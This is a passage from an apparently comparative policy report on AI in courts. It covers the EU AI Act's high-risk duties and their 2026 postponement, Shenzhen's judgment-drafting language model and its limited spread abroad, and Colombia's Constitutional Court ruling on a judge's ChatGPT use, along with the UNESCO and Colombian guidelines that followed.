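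The Commission's draft treats AI that writes payment orders as high-risk, with no exemption. Estonia's payment-order system runs on fixed steps, so it appears to fall outside the Act's definition of AI and avoid the duties. If Brazil's Athos were European, its grouping of similar appeals would probably be exempt as preparatory work. VICTOR is harder to classify. Sorting claims by type is exempt, but recommending whether a case is admissible is not, and a theme that VICTOR suggests can send an appeal back to the lower court.

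China's similar-case systems would clearly be high-risk, since they can suggest an outcome. Alerts that a finished ruling departs from earlier ones are a less clear case, because the third condition in Article 6(3) could be read to exempt them. But an alert that also assesses the individual judge may amount to profiling, which rules out the exemption.

### What the duties require

A court that builds a high-risk tool for its own use is both the tool's provider and its deployer (the Act's word for a professional user), so it has both sets of duties. As provider, it must run a risk-management process for as long as the tool is in use. For the tool that proposes how the law applies, the court would have to look for foreseeable problems, such as reliance on overturned precedents or weaker results for some groups of litigants, then reduce those risks and test the result. It must also check the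 training data for bias and keep technical documentation.

The EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically, and the logs must be kept for at least six months. They would help a reviewer reconstruct what the software did in a disputed case. But many appeals take longer than six months, so a court that kept only the minimum could lose the logs before anyone asked for them.

The Act requires human oversight to be part of the tool's design. The person overseeing the tool must be able to understand its limits, notice when they are starting to trust it too much, override or ignore its output, and stop it. As deployer, the court must assign oversight to people with the training and authority to do it. The Act goes further than Brazil's 2020 rules by making the designer responsible for whether a busy judge can realistically overrule the tool.

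Public bodies have extra duties under the Act. Before first using a high-risk system, they must assess how it could affect fundamental rights (Council of the EU, 2024). They must also register their use of the system in the EU database, although the public cannot see entries on migration and law enforcement. They must tell people when a high-risk system is helping to decide about them. People can ask for an explanation of the system's role if the decision seriously affects them, but the Act gives them no right to refuse its use. Each member state decides how far its public authorities can be fined, so a court that ignores these duties may face a small fine or none.

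### The postponement

The European Commission published its *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), a package of amendments, on 19 November 2025. The Council gave its final approval on 29 June 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) then took effect on 27 July, six days before the old deadline.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The first bans |
| 2 August 2026 | The original start of the duties for Annex III systems, now superseded |
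| 2 December 2027 | Duties for Annex III systems, including those for courts, benefits and migration |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products such as lifts and toys |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for public authorities' older high-risk systems |

In the new law, the European Union blamed late preparation. The technical standards that tell a provider how to comply were not ready, many national authorities and assessment procedures were not in place, and compliance was proving more burdensome than expected. The Council put more weight on the economy. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a statement published by the EU's diplomatic service, EEAS, a minister from Cyprus, which held the Council presidency, called the law a decisive step towards a more competitive Union. Both reasons are believable, since officials had failed to deliver the standards and guidance on time, and EU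 leaders had been promising since 2024 to cut regulatory burdens.

The last date in the table, August 2030, gives public bodies a reason to start using high-risk tools early. If a court starts using one in November 2027 and makes no significant change to its design, it has until August 2030 to comply. If it first uses the tool a month later, it must comply at once. The 2030 deadline was already in the 2024 text, but postponing the start of the high-risk rules gave courts more time to add tools that qualify for it. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, updated in October 2026, gives 2028 as the year the Act takes full effect, but courts have until 2030 for the high-risk tools they already use.

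### Why the market does little here

Bradford's theory depends on non-divisibility, meaning that companies find it cheaper to make one product than two. A company selling case-analysis software to courts in Madrid and Bogotá would not meet this condition. The Bogotá version needs Colombian statutes and precedents, so the company has to build a separate version anyway, and it can leave out the European logs and paperwork at little extra cost.

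Transcription and translation software can be exported with fewer changes. But the Commission's draft does not classify court transcription as high-risk, so its makers have few EU requirements that they could also follow abroad. The Act places the most requirements on the court products that are least likely to be exported.

A foreign court that builds its own tool has no market incentive to follow the Act, but the Act can still apply to it directly. *Comparative Global AI Regulation* (Chun, Schroeder de Witt and Elkins, 2024) notes that the Act also covers systems whose output is used in the EU. It exempts foreign public authorities that use AI under judicial cooperation agreements with the EU or its members, if there are adequate safeguards. Without this exemption, the Act might apply to AI used to draft a foreign judgment that is enforced in Spain.

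General-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, are a more promising channel. Their makers sell much the same model everywhere and have separate duties under the Act, so a court in Brazil may benefit from documentation written for Europe. But a court outside the EU must negotiate for the information and technical access it needs, whereas a company that builds a high-risk tool on such a model for EU courts can insist on a written agreement covering them.

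### Did lawmakers copy it?

If the market does little to spread the Act, its influence on courts must come mainly from lawmakers who copy it, which is the de jure form of the Brussels Effect. Chun and colleagues cite the Philippines as a precedent, saying that it took the right to be forgotten from the EU's General Data Protection Regulation. But the Philippine law is from 2012 and the EU regulation from 2016, so any borrowing must have been from older European law.

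Chun and colleagues cite the legal scholars Marco Almada and Anca Radu for the view that the Act could become the de facto standard in much of the Western and developing world, though the two scholars are less enthusiastic about that prospect than this suggests. The Act relies heavily on product-safety law, under which a manufacturer tests and documents a product before selling it. Almada and Radu worry that countries imitating the Act may copy this method without the protection of rights that the EU hopes to promote. This matters especially in courts, where someone who loses a case after a judge relied on faulty software needs a way to challenge the ruling, which product testing and documentation don't provide.

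Mei and Broyde object to treating European values as neutral design principles that suit any political tradition. Their objection concerns whether the rules deserve to spread, so it isn't evidence that they haven't. Crum's finding of mutual trial and revision comes closer to contradicting the idea of one-way imitation. Chun and colleagues also provide some evidence against it, despite their own expectations. In 2024, China was regulating one use of AI at a time, and the United States was relying mostly on existing agencies and individual states. Neither had adopted a general law like the EU's.

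Other countries varied in how closely they followed the EU in 2025 and 2026, and South Korea came closest. Its AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, puts added duties on "high-impact" AI, a category similar to the EU's high-risk systems. The list includes decisions about eligibility for public services but has no separate entry for courts. The maximum fine is 30 million won, roughly 20,000 dollars, compared with up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover for companies that break the EU's high-risk rules.

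Unlike the EU AI Act, Japan's 2025 law promotes AI through voluntary cooperation and has no penalties for companies that misuse it. Canada came closer to the EU's approach to courts in 2023, when its government proposed a list of high-impact uses for a pending AI bill, including AI that a court or administrative body uses to make decisions about a party to a case. The bill died when Parliament's session ended in January 2025. Brazil's Senate approved an AI bill with risk categories in December 2024, and the country's courts have had their own new AI rules since 2025.

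The evidence supports a modest version of the Brussels Effect. The idea of sorting AI by risk has spread, but the EU's detailed duties have spread much less. The Act's entry for courts has hardly spread at all. The spread of risk sorting is also weak evidence that countries copied the Act, because Canada's earlier directive on automated government decisions already sorted systems by impact.

The Council of Europe's convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law suits public bodies better, because a treaty is addressed to governments and not to sellers. It opened for signature in September 2024. Golpayegani, Lasek-Markey and colleagues (2026), in *What Does AI Success Look Like?*, count 18 signatory countries besides the EU, including Canada, Japan and Uruguay. None had ratified it by March 2026, so it was not yet binding.

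### What the delay did to the Act's appeal

The postponement cannot explain the limited imitation of the Act abroad, because the Commission proposed it only in November 2025. By then, South Korea had passed its law (December 2024), Canada's bill had died (January 2025), and Japan had passed its law (May 2025).

The delay may matter more for countries that are still deciding. European courts will have no results for them to learn from until at least 2028. Until then, a foreign lawmaker can copy the Act for its reputation or its wording, but not because it has worked. Bradford thinks detailed EU rules appeal to countries with few regulators, but the high-risk duties were delayed because they depend on technical standards and supervisory bodies that the EU itself could not prepare on time. A poorer country might reasonably conclude that it could copy the text and still be unable to apply it.

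The Act could still guide other countries despite the postponement. Its list of high-risk uses does not depend on the missing standards, and the Commission's 2026 examples may help a foreign court more than the Act's general wording. Any ministry can use the examples to judge whether a tool only transcribes or also suggests an answer. The postponement also gives other countries time to see which parts the EU keeps. South Korea's duties on public-service decisions already apply, so it may gain experience with such rules before any European country does.

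## 2022 to 2026: China's court language models and their reach abroad

While the EU wrote and then postponed its rules for AI in courts, Chinese courts began using language models, the type of software behind ChatGPT, to draft parts of their judgments. China's earlier smart-court tools mainly found laws and similar cases and filled in standard documents. In July 2022 the journalist Stephen Chen reported a claim by the Supreme People's Court that AI had a role in every verdict, though in many cases that role may have been only a search result. A language model can go further and write the reasoning that connects a case file to a given result, which is the part of a judgment that tells the losing side why it lost.

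### The Shenzhen system

The Shenzhen Intermediate People's Court, the higher of the city's two court levels, started its language model project in 2023 and launched the system on 28 June 2024. Liu Zhuang, a law professor at the University of Hong Kong who has followed the project since its early days, explained it in an interview with the business news outlet Yicai (第一财经), *AI参与深圳超60万件案件审理，司法公正如何保障？* (2026). The court paid for the work and assigned 11 judges to it full time to make sure the software did what judges needed. Its partner was the AI company ModelBest, according to Sabra's *AI in Global Majority Judicial Systems*. The developers further trained a general Chinese language model on about two trillion characters of laws, judgments, legal scholarship and answers to judges' questions.

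| Stage | What the system does | What the judge does |
|---|---|---|
| Before the hearing | Summarises the claim, the defence and the evidence, and lists the disputed issues | Reviews and corrects the summary |
| Hearing | Suggests questions, records statements and flags contradictions | Chooses what to ask |
| Decision | Finds relevant laws and similar cases | Reaches a preliminary decision |
| Judgment | Drafts the reasoning for that decision | Revises the draft and takes responsibility for it |

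In one long-running loan dispute, the software detected a mismatch between the agreements and the interest rates. The judge, Fu Luqi, questioned the parties about it and settled the case in a single hearing, according to Newsgd's *China's local judicial systems embrace AI to improve efficiency*.

Liu expects that for at least ten years, judges will keep deciding cases before the model writes the judgment. He argues that language models cannot yet weigh evidence reliably and that Chinese judges are responsible for the quality of their cases for life. But the judge's decision may still depend on the software, which summarizes the case and lists the disputed issues beforehand. If the summary leaves out a fact, the judge may never consider it.

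Many judges resisted the system at first because they had to learn a new way of working, but most accepted it after trying it. Judges who handle small-loan cases remain uninterested because those cases need little reasoning. Some judges find it weak on the most complex cases, although others use it regularly for difficult company disputes. One court vice-president worried that it would widen the gap between judges who are good with AI and those who aren't.

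### Figures from Shenzhen

Most of the numbers come from the Shenzhen court. By its count, each judge handled an average of 744 cases in 2025, 249 more than the year before (Zheng, 2026, *AI helped Shenzhen judges handle cases 50% faster*). That is an increase of about 50% in cases per judge, but it doesn't measure how long each case took. The baseline is also uncertain, because Newsgd's late-2024 article gave a normal load of nearly 600 cases per judge, which would make the rise only about a quarter. The two counts may define a case or a judge differently.

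In the system's first months, from July to September 2024, the courts finished 31% more civil and commercial cases than a year earlier, while the number per judge rose by 48.5%. Output per judge can grow faster than total output only if fewer judges share the work or the method of counting changes. Part of the gain per judge therefore probably did not come from the software. None of these figures compares judges who used the system with similar judges who did not.

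Liu and Li argue in *How do judges use large language models?* (2024) that a model may strengthen a judge's errors when it writes the reasons for a decision the judge has already made. A judge who has to write the argument personally may discover that it doesn't hold together, but a model will usually produce a fluent defense of the same decision, so the judge loses that chance to reconsider. Their experiment with real judges gave mixed results, and Liu said in 2026 that the evidence was still insufficient.

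Liu is less worried about invented law. The system looks up statutes in an official database before it writes, and Chinese judgments do not rest their reasoning on earlier cases, so the model has few occasions to invent a case. *AI for China's Courts* (Sprick, 2026) reports less reassuring test results. On LawBench, a set of tests for Chinese legal language models, the models did well at predicting criminal sentences and calculating criminal damages but much worse at citing the right article of a law or applying it. Looking up the statute should help a model cite the right article but is less likely to help it apply the statute correctly. Neither the Shenzhen system nor the national model has a published LawBench score.

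### The national model and its local rivals

The Supreme People's Court introduced its own legal model, Faxin, in November 2024. It draws on four official collections: published judgments, selected model cases, a legal reference library, and an internal service that answers court staff's questions about applying the law. Ferrari and colleagues put the total at 320 million entries and 3.67 trillion characters. The court's publishing house managed the project, and ModelBest developed the model with a laboratory at Tsinghua University. According to marketing material, Faxin "steadfastly upholds a correct political orientation".

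Faxin searches these collections and writes legal text on request, and the public can also ask it for legal advice. At the launch, its promoters said it had improved the speed and quality of work in a Shenzhen court, according to Practice Source's *China unveils AI model to facilitate judicial work*. A judge may still depart from its recommendation, but doing so triggers the supervisory alert that Ferrari and colleagues describe.

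Other courts had started on their own. In 2023 the intermediate court in Suzhou tested a system that drafts judgments from information collected during a case, beginning with loan, labour and housing-lease disputes. The court claimed 70% accuracy, according to The Asia Business Daily's *A Country Where AI Writes Court Rulings... Chinese Courts Claim "70% Accuracy"*. Whatever that percentage measures, a judge who doesn't know which parts of a draft are wrong has to check all of it. The Blavatnik School of Government credits the drafting system at the Hainan High People's Court with a 70% cut in the time needed to write a judgment.

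Sprick cites a 2023 report on court digitisation that found 98% of Chinese courts using generative AI. That is hard to believe if it means drafting judgments, because Suzhou's system was still news that November. The figure probably includes much simpler tools.

The Supreme People's Court has been choosing which local systems to spread. In April 2024 it began testing one from Zhejiang in six provincial-level regions. It later built functions of the Shenzhen system into the national case-handling platform, and 23 courts in 11 provinces were trying them out by September 2026. In November 2026 the Supreme People's Court reported that the pilots used a model it owns the rights to, and that it was consulting on new rules for AI-assisted trials.

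The people it consulted asked for a separate chapter of prohibitions and more input from front-line judges. They agreed that quality should come before efficiency and that courts must not push ahead blindly to be first. Caixin's *Two Sessions* (2026) reported a similar tone from the court's president, Zhang Jun, who told the national legislature in March that development must proceed "steadily and prudently".

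### Language models in local government

Chinese agencies adopted language models faster than the courts did. In January 2025 the company DeepSeek released a strong language model that anyone could download, and within weeks local governments were running it on their own computers. That February, Futian, a district of Shenzhen, presented 70 "digital employees", AI programs that help with tasks such as checking official documents and directing residents' requests to the right office. Each has a human "guardian" who is responsible for it.

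In October 2025 the Cyberspace Administration and the National Development and Reform Commission issued national guidance on language models in government. The guidance limits the models to a supporting role and tells counties to reuse computing power and models from higher levels of government instead of building their own.

A general model can check the format of a letter or find the right department with little extra training, so a district could start almost at once, whereas the Shenzhen court needed a year and 11 judges. The guardian resembles the judge who signs a draft, but residents have weaker protection than litigants. A litigant receives a written judgment and can usually appeal, but a resident whose request goes to the wrong office may never learn that software sent it there.

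### The Beijing Effect

Chinese court technology might spread abroad in the way *The Beijing Effect*, by legal scholars Erie and Streinz, describes. They studied whether the Digital Silk Road, China's programme of building cables, data centres and other digital infrastructure in other countries, changes how those countries govern data. They describe both a push from China and a pull from the host country. Chinese companies supply the infrastructure, and governments in developing countries want it. Many of these governments also like the Chinese idea of "data sovereignty", under which a state controls the data that its territory produces and receives.

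Unlike the Brussels Effect, the Beijing Effect works through equipment and through governments that choose to imitate China. Erie and Streinz therefore reject the common view that China simply exports a finished authoritarian system. They also think the promised sovereignty is largely illusory, because the suppliers remain, to varying degrees, under the influence of the Chinese Communist Party. Their fieldwork took place in Pakistan between 2017 and 2020 and concerned data governance in general, so courts are a new test for the theory.

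There is no clear evidence that Chinese companies are building case systems or drafting tools for foreign judges, or that other countries' rules are starting to resemble China's.

iFlytek, which helped build Shanghai's System 206, would be an obvious exporter. Its court products were in use in 31 Chinese provinces by 2023, according to China Daily's *iFlytek launches smart justice solutions* (2023). It has since signed agreements with partners in Laos, Malaysia and Thailand, but the example that China Daily (2026) gives is a centre in Malaysia for translating and dubbing television and film.

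Revenue at Tongdahai, a listed company that sells software to Chinese courts, fell by 16% to 369 million yuan in 2025, according to 通达海's *2025 年年度报告* (2026). The company blamed weak demand from courts. The new markets it named were police legal departments and the Party committees that oversee law enforcement, both in China.

Officials from 20 countries, including Vietnam, Singapore, Brazil and Portugal, have visited the Shenzhen court to study its system, according to 百姓关注's *深圳建成全球首个AI辅助审判系统* (2026), an item from a provincial broadcaster in Guizhou. The broadcaster called Shenzhen's rules for using the system a "Chinese standard" that the legal world widely accepts at home and abroad, but it named no foreign court that had adopted them. Law for ASEAN, a Thai government legal website, carries a case study of AI in China's courts. Visits and case studies help governments learn and could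 lead to borrowing later, but a visit is weak evidence of borrowing. Brazil sent officials even though its courts had their own tools years before Shenzhen did.

India's Supreme Court published draft rules in June 2026 that are far more cautious than China's practice, according to ThePrint's *AI in courts* (2026). The draft rules treat AI as an aid to research, translation and case management and give it no substantive role in deciding cases.

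### Kazakhstan

Kazakhstan looks like a strong candidate for Chinese influence because it borders China and its courts have similar tools. Since December 2023 a system called Digital Judicial Analytics has compared rulings, flagged unusual ones and predicted the outcome of civil cases. It can also summarise a claim and suggest questions for each side, much like the Shenzhen system. A prototype that drafts decisions was nearly finished when the country's chief justice, Aslambek Mergaliyev, described these projects in *Digital transformation of the judicial system*.

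Mergaliyev does not mention China. He attributes the tools to 15 years of Kazakhstan's own electronic records, including more than 15 million final decisions that the courts converted into machine-readable form. Some of the automation is also much simpler than a language model. When a creditor asks a court to stop a debtor from leaving the country, the software checks that the debt is above a fixed threshold and that the debtor received proper notice. If so, it drafts the order within a minute and a judge signs it. Kazakhstan changed its Code of Civil Procedure to allow such drafts.

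In an article for Asia Law Portal, Nail Akhmetzakirov, the head of Kazakhstan's court administration, mentions China only in passing, citing its internet courts and Singapore's online litigation system as examples of a global trend. He writes that Kazakhstan's courts are developing their "judge's assistant" with the country's digital ministry and an AI centre in Astana.

Kazakhstan has contacts with Chinese experts. In November 2025 a Chinese university helped hold a forum on AI in law in Astana, according to Astana IT University's *The AIFC Court and IAC held a forum*. Kazakhstan also talks to other countries. In April 2026 its supreme court and Russia's agreed to study each other's use of AI, Interfax-Kazakhstan (2026) reported. China's internet courts, the first of which opened in 2017, may have influenced the ones Kazakhstan plans, but Kazakhstan's drafting tools appear to be domestic.

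### Why a court's language model is hard to export

Like Brazil's VICTOR, the Shenzhen system is tied to one country's law, so a foreign court would have to retrain it on local statutes and judgments and find judges with time to correct its mistakes. The system also follows the Supreme People's Court's document templates and runs inside the Chinese courts' network, so a foreign buyer would have to rebuild those parts for its own case files and procedure. The tool that moved from Argentina to Colombia had to change almost completely, even though the two countries share a language.

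The system is difficult to spread even within China. Liu points out that some courts in central and western cities have lighter caseloads and less complete digital files, so the system may not be worth the computing cost there. A poorer country with paper files would face the same problem and a language barrier.

Foreign judges would also struggle to check what the model had learned. Chinese courts put 19.2 million judgments online in 2020 but only about 5 million in 2023, recovering to about 11 million by 2025. A fuller national library of judgments, opened in January 2024, is available only to court staff. A country that wanted control over its own data would have little reason to accept a model trained on records it could not inspect.

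Sprick thinks authoritarian governments may copy China's approach, in which the state chooses the training data and tests the model's answers for political loyalty. They could do this without buying a Chinese system, but Sprick gives no example of a government that has copied the approach.

General-purpose models could reach foreign courts more easily. iFlytek has released a large model openly, and any court could adapt such a model to its own law without buying a Chinese court product. That would fit part of the Beijing Effect, because the court would depend on a Chinese supplier's choices about what the model learned. But the model would not bring Chinese courts' working methods, such as alerts to supervisors or having a judge decide before the model writes, so the foreign court would have to choose its own.

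## 2023 to 2025: ChatGPT in a Colombian judgment and UNESCO's guidelines

On 30 January 2023, two months after ChatGPT's release, a judge in Cartagena, Colombia, used the free version in a judgment. The Shenzhen court, by contrast, spent about a year preparing a language model for its judges. Colombia's Constitutional Court responded to the Cartagena judgment with a ruling on AI for every judge in the country, and one of the judgment's first critics later drafted guidelines for UNESCO.

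### Four questions to ChatGPT

The case concerned a young boy with autism whose mother lived in extreme poverty. His health insurer charged fees for his care and did not act on her request to waive them. She filed a tutela, the type of urgent claim that PretorIA helps the Constitutional Court sort, and won in December 2022. The insurer appealed, and the case went to Juan Manuel Padilla García, a labour judge.

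*Sentencia T-323 de 2024*, the Constitutional Court's later ruling on the case, describes how Padilla decided the appeal. He first relied on a 2016 decision that had freed another autistic child's family from such fees. He then found that the insurer had not disproved the mother's claim that she couldn't pay. These grounds were enough to decide the appeal in her favour, but he added that he would use AI to "extend the arguments" of his decision. He put four questions to ChatGPT and included the answers in the judgment.

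| Padilla's question | ChatGPT's answer, in brief |
|---|---|
| Is an autistic minor exempt from fees for therapy? | Yes, under Law 1753 of 2015 |
| Should courts grant tutelas in these cases? | Probably, if the fee harms the child's right to health, but each case is different |
| Is charging the fee a barrier to health care? | In some cases, especially for poor families |
| Has the Constitutional Court ruled favourably in similar cases? | Yes, with no ruling named |

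ChatGPT's first answer cited the wrong law, although Padilla had written that he checked the information. Law 1753 is a national development plan, and the exemption comes from other rules. The fourth answer added nothing to the precedent he had already cited.

The judge said he used ChatGPT to save time writing judgments, not to replace judges. He cited Law 2213 of 2022 as his legal basis. That law promotes information technology in court proceedings, mainly online hearings and electronic documents, and does not mention AI. He later testified under oath that he had made the decision himself and wanted the public to see where the text came from. He compared using ChatGPT to looking up a document in a library's files, but the comparison is weak because ChatGPT may invent a document that doesn't exist.

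The judgment made news in Colombia and abroad. Juan David Gutiérrez, a Colombian scholar who is now at the Universidad de los Andes, put the same questions to ChatGPT and published the answers on Twitter. He accepted that judges could use such tools for some writing tasks, but said Padilla's use was neither responsible nor ethical and that judges urgently needed digital training. Lorena Flórez Rojas, a legal scholar, pointed out that Padilla could have used search tools built on Colombian case law. Both later gave the Constitutional Court their opinions on the case.

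### Why the judgment stood

The plaintiff had won, so she had no reason to challenge the judgment, although the Blavatnik School of Government writes that she challenged it for relying on ChatGPT. The file went to the Constitutional Court automatically, as every tutela ruling does, and in April 2023 a selection panel did not select it for review. Two of the Court's justices and the national ombudsman then asked the Court to reconsider, arguing that Colombia had no rules for this use of AI. Another panel selected the case that June.

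The Court questioned Padilla and consulted universities, judges' associations and OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. In March 2024 the office of the justice in charge also asked ChatGPT the questions Padilla had asked it. The answers changed depending on whether the user claimed to be a judge, claimed to be a student or didn't say who they were.

The legal issue was due process, which in Colombia includes the right to a properly reasoned decision by the competent judge. The Court therefore had to determine whether Padilla or ChatGPT had decided the appeal, and whether the reasons were his own or a product of the software's errors and biases.

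On 2 August 2024 the Court held that Padilla had not breached due process. He had stated his position, identified the relevant law and precedent, and applied them to the boy's case before he turned to ChatGPT. The chatbot's text contained no assessment of the evidence and did not replace his reasoning. The Court still concluded that he had misused the tool. Printing the exchange was only partly transparent, because he didn't explain how ChatGPT worked or its limits. He had also passed on a false legal reference and asked ChatGPT, without giving it any context, how such cases should be decided. He protected the family's privacy by entering no personal data.

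The reasoning depends heavily on the order of events, and the evidence for that order came from Padilla's text and testimony. A judgment shows how a judge presents an argument, which may differ from how the judge reached it. That doubt matters little here, because an earlier precedent and the first judge's decision both supported the same result. In a harder case, a judge could ask a chatbot first and then write up the reasons in the traditional order, without the judgment showing that this had happened.

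### What the Court allowed and barred

The Court let judges use AI to manage documents, support their work, and correct or summarise texts. It required that people interpret the facts, weigh the evidence, give the reasons and make the decision. The drafting stage of the Shenzhen system would probably break this rule, because the model writes the reasons.

For general tools such as ChatGPT, the Court also distinguished between descriptive and normative questions. Judges may ask what autism spectrum disorder is, or which sources to consult on the health rights of autistic children, but they must check the answers. They may not ask how to resolve a case, which rules out Padilla's second question.

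The Court listed twelve principles, including transparency, responsibility, privacy, equality, verification, human control and the rule that AI may not replace human reasoning. It said transparency requires a judge to tell the parties about the tool, explain how it works and what its limits are, justify the need for it, and show where its output appears in the decision.

Judges are also instructed to avoid "black box" algorithms, whose inputs and results are known but whose processing is not. This instruction is harder to follow because ChatGPT fits that description fairly well, so a strict reading would forbid the tool that the Court had just allowed judges to use under conditions.

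A tutela ruling normally binds only the parties, but the Court extended this one to other people in the same situation. It also ordered the Higher Council of the Judiciary, which administers Colombia's courts, to issue guidance on generative AI within four months. The Council had to continue training judges, monitor how they used AI and publish the results. The Court encouraged the judiciary to develop its own AI platform. The Court also acknowledged that its criteria were a first attempt that would need revision.

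Foreign experience also influenced the ruling. The Court discussed COMPAS and the finding of racial bias in it, and drew on a charter on AI in public administration from an intergovernmental organisation of Latin American countries, Spain and Portugal.

### Opening the state's source code

The Constitutional Court addressed software in government agencies six months later. The case began in August 2020, when Juan Carlos Upegui, who co-wrote the Dejusticia study of PretorIA, asked the government for the source code of CoronApp, its COVID-19 app. The agency in charge refused, saying that disclosure could endanger users' private data, that the app was still changing and that the code was under copyright. Two lower courts sided with the government.

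In *Sentencia T-067/25*, decided on 26 February 2025, the Corte Constitucional reversed the lower courts' rulings. Under Colombian law, an agency that withholds public information must show that secrecy serves a legitimate aim and falls under an exception listed in the law. It must also show that disclosure would cause a present, probable and specific harm that outweighs the public interest in it. The agencies had not shown this. CoronApp's code was separate from its users' records, which the agencies could protect with passwords and access controls.

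The Court treated algorithmic transparency as part of the right to public information. People should be able to understand how an automated system handles data and reaches decisions that affect them. Publishing the code is one way to do this, but a meaningful explanation may be better if publication would create disproportionate risks to national security or reveal trade secrets. The agency must choose the option that gives the most access without disproportionate harm to other rights.

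This puts more of the burden on the state than the Wisconsin court did in the COMPAS case. But CoronApp belonged to the government, while COMPAS belongs to a company. Since the Court left room for trade secrets, a Colombian defendant might get an explanation of a commercial risk score but not its formula.

The Court ordered the health ministry to hand over the code and its version history, according to the Blavatnik School of Government. Upegui had waited four and a half years, so the ruling is more useful for later systems than for CoronApp. On 30 September 2025, following another Court order, the inspector general (Procuraduría General de la Nación) and the ombudsman (Defensoría del Pueblo) issued a directive for public bodies, *Estandares sobre transparencia algorítmica para los sistemas algorítmicos utilizados por el Estado* (2025). According to the law firm Cuatrecasas, public bodies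 must publish information about the algorithmic systems they use and answer requests for source code with either the code or an explanation of it. Their contractors must follow the directive too.

### UNESCO's survey and draft

UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, had meanwhile surveyed legal professionals about AI. UNESCO (2024) reported that 93% were familiar with the technology and 44% already used tools such as ChatGPT at work, but only 9% said their organisations had issued guidelines or provided training. The survey's target group included prosecutors and lawyers, so the 44% is not a share of judges. People interested in AI were probably also more likely to answer. A July 2024 survey of Colombian court staff found lower use, about 30%, mostly of commercial and free generative tools.

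UNESCO already had a programme for judges, the Judges' Initiative, which by late 2025 had trained more than 36,000 judicial professionals in 160 countries, according to Digital Watch's *UNESCO launches AI guidelines for courts and tribunals* (2025). To provide the missing guidance, UNESCO commissioned a text from Gutiérrez, who had criticised the Cartagena judgment. Experts commented on two versions in May and June 2024, and in August UNESCO opened a third to public comment.

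The draft has 13 principles and separate advice for court organisations and individual judges. An organisation should assess a system's impact on human rights before using it, allow outside audits and publish a list of its tools. A judge should disclose the use of AI, verify the output and let the parties contest any decision informed by AI. The draft warns that general-purpose chatbots are unreliable for legal analysis. It recommends using AI to find material the user already knows and can evaluate, and advises against using it to research an unfamiliar subject.

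UNESCO's guidelines drew some of their material from early adopters. Gutiérrez used Brazil's VICTOR and India's SUVAS as examples, and counted Brazil's 2020 rules among the few official texts on AI in courts. His notes also mention an online collection of AI projects run by Brazil's CNJ, which may have inspired the advice to publish a list of tools. These references are better evidence that people abroad read Brazil's rules than anything from the years just after the rules were adopted.

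### Colombia's rules of December 2024

The Higher Council of the Judiciary had begun work on AI before the Constitutional Court ordered it to, so the order added a deadline and minimum contents to an existing project. Gutiérrez and Peralta describe a course on AI that the Council's judicial school and the Universidad de los Andes offered in the first half of 2024, and 1,391 court staff answered a survey when it began. That year the Council also helped organise a round table to plan rules for AI in the justice system, with 60 people attending in person, according to Universidad de los Andes' *Tercera mesa multi-actor sobre regulación de IA en Colombia* (2024).

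On 10 October 2024 the Higher Council of the Judiciary formed an alliance with UNESCO, which commented on the Council's work and shared its own work. The Council issued the resulting *Agreement PCSJA24-12243* (2024) on 16 December. It binds about 38,000 judges and court employees and classifies uses of AI by how close they come to the court's decision.

| Type of use | Examples | Condition |
|---|---|---|
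| Administrative work | Letters, translations, minutes, scheduling | Basic duties, such as checking results |
| Support for a case | Finding case law, transcribing hearings, drafting procedural orders | Detailed review of the output |
| Work close to the decision | Summarising testimony, simulating outcomes, helping with reasons | Special care over transparency, accountability and privacy |
| Barred | Assessing evidence, making value judgements, solving legal problems | No exception |

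Under the rules, staff should also avoid free versions of general chatbots, such as the one Padilla used. If AI contributes to a decision, the judge must name the tool, model and company, give the date, purpose and prompts, and mark the text the tool produced. Padilla printed his questions and the answers, but that would not meet the current requirements.

The boundary between the table's last two rows is unclear. AI may help with decisions in standardised, recurring cases but may not solve legal problems, and a recurring case still contains a legal problem. The Council also forbids judges to give reasons or make decisions "based exclusively" on a tool's answers, so a judge who adds a sentence to the tool's answer might claim to comply.

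For any use beyond administrative work, staff must reject tools that don't reveal where their training data came from. Few developers of commercial language models disclose this in full, so a strict reading would rule out most of the products judges are likely to have. The rules include no specific penalties, and as of March 2026 training was neither mandatory nor systematic, according to the Blavatnik School. Judges have also reported unofficial use of ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot to draft and summarise. Later Colombian rulings on invented citations have relied on T-323, so the courts provide some enforcement.

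### Which text came from where

There are three of the four kinds of evidence for borrowing in Colombia's rules: an express citation, similar wording and shared experts. In the preamble, the Council cites T-323 and says it used the principles UNESCO "has been formulating", meaning those in a draft. Eleven of the Council's 15 principles correspond to the Constitutional Court's list. The other four (the primacy of fundamental rights, governance shared with outside groups, information security and explainability) have counterparts in UNESCO's draft.

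Some sentences are also close to UNESCO's. Both texts recommend tools that are more transparent about their training data and let users judge its quality and integrity. Their definitions of generative AI and explainable AI are also nearly identical, but UNESCO had quoted both from other sources. The definition of generative AI came from CEPEJ, which the Council lists among its references, so the Council may have taken the European wording directly from CEPEJ or through UNESCO.

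The same experts also worked on several of the texts. Gutiérrez advised the Constitutional Court, wrote UNESCO's first draft and studied the Council's trainees. Felipe Guzmán, a consultant to the Council, contributed to UNESCO's draft, as did Agneris Sampieri, a Mexican lawyer who had advised the Constitutional Court. This overlap makes it hard to tell who influenced whom, but Colombia and UNESCO probably learned from each other.

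Colombia used a draft of UNESCO's guidelines because it adopted its rules almost a year before UNESCO released the final version on 3 December 2025. UNESCO had planned to publish in November 2024, when Colombia could still have used the final text. The Blavatnik School of Government's page now wrongly calls Colombia the first country to implement the 2025 guidelines. An earlier version of the page, dated September 2025, correctly referred to the draft.

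### What the early mistake achieved

The Cartagena case gave Colombia an unusually early constitutional ruling on judges' use of generative AI, for reasons that may not exist elsewhere. Padilla disclosed that he had used ChatGPT, and without that disclosure the Court would probably have had nothing to review. The justices could also take up the question without a complaint from either party and extend their answer beyond the case. Brazil's many separate lawsuits over automated pension refusals have produced no such general ruling. The mistake was also fairly harmless because the boy's family deserved to win and did, so the Court could criticise the method without overturning the result.

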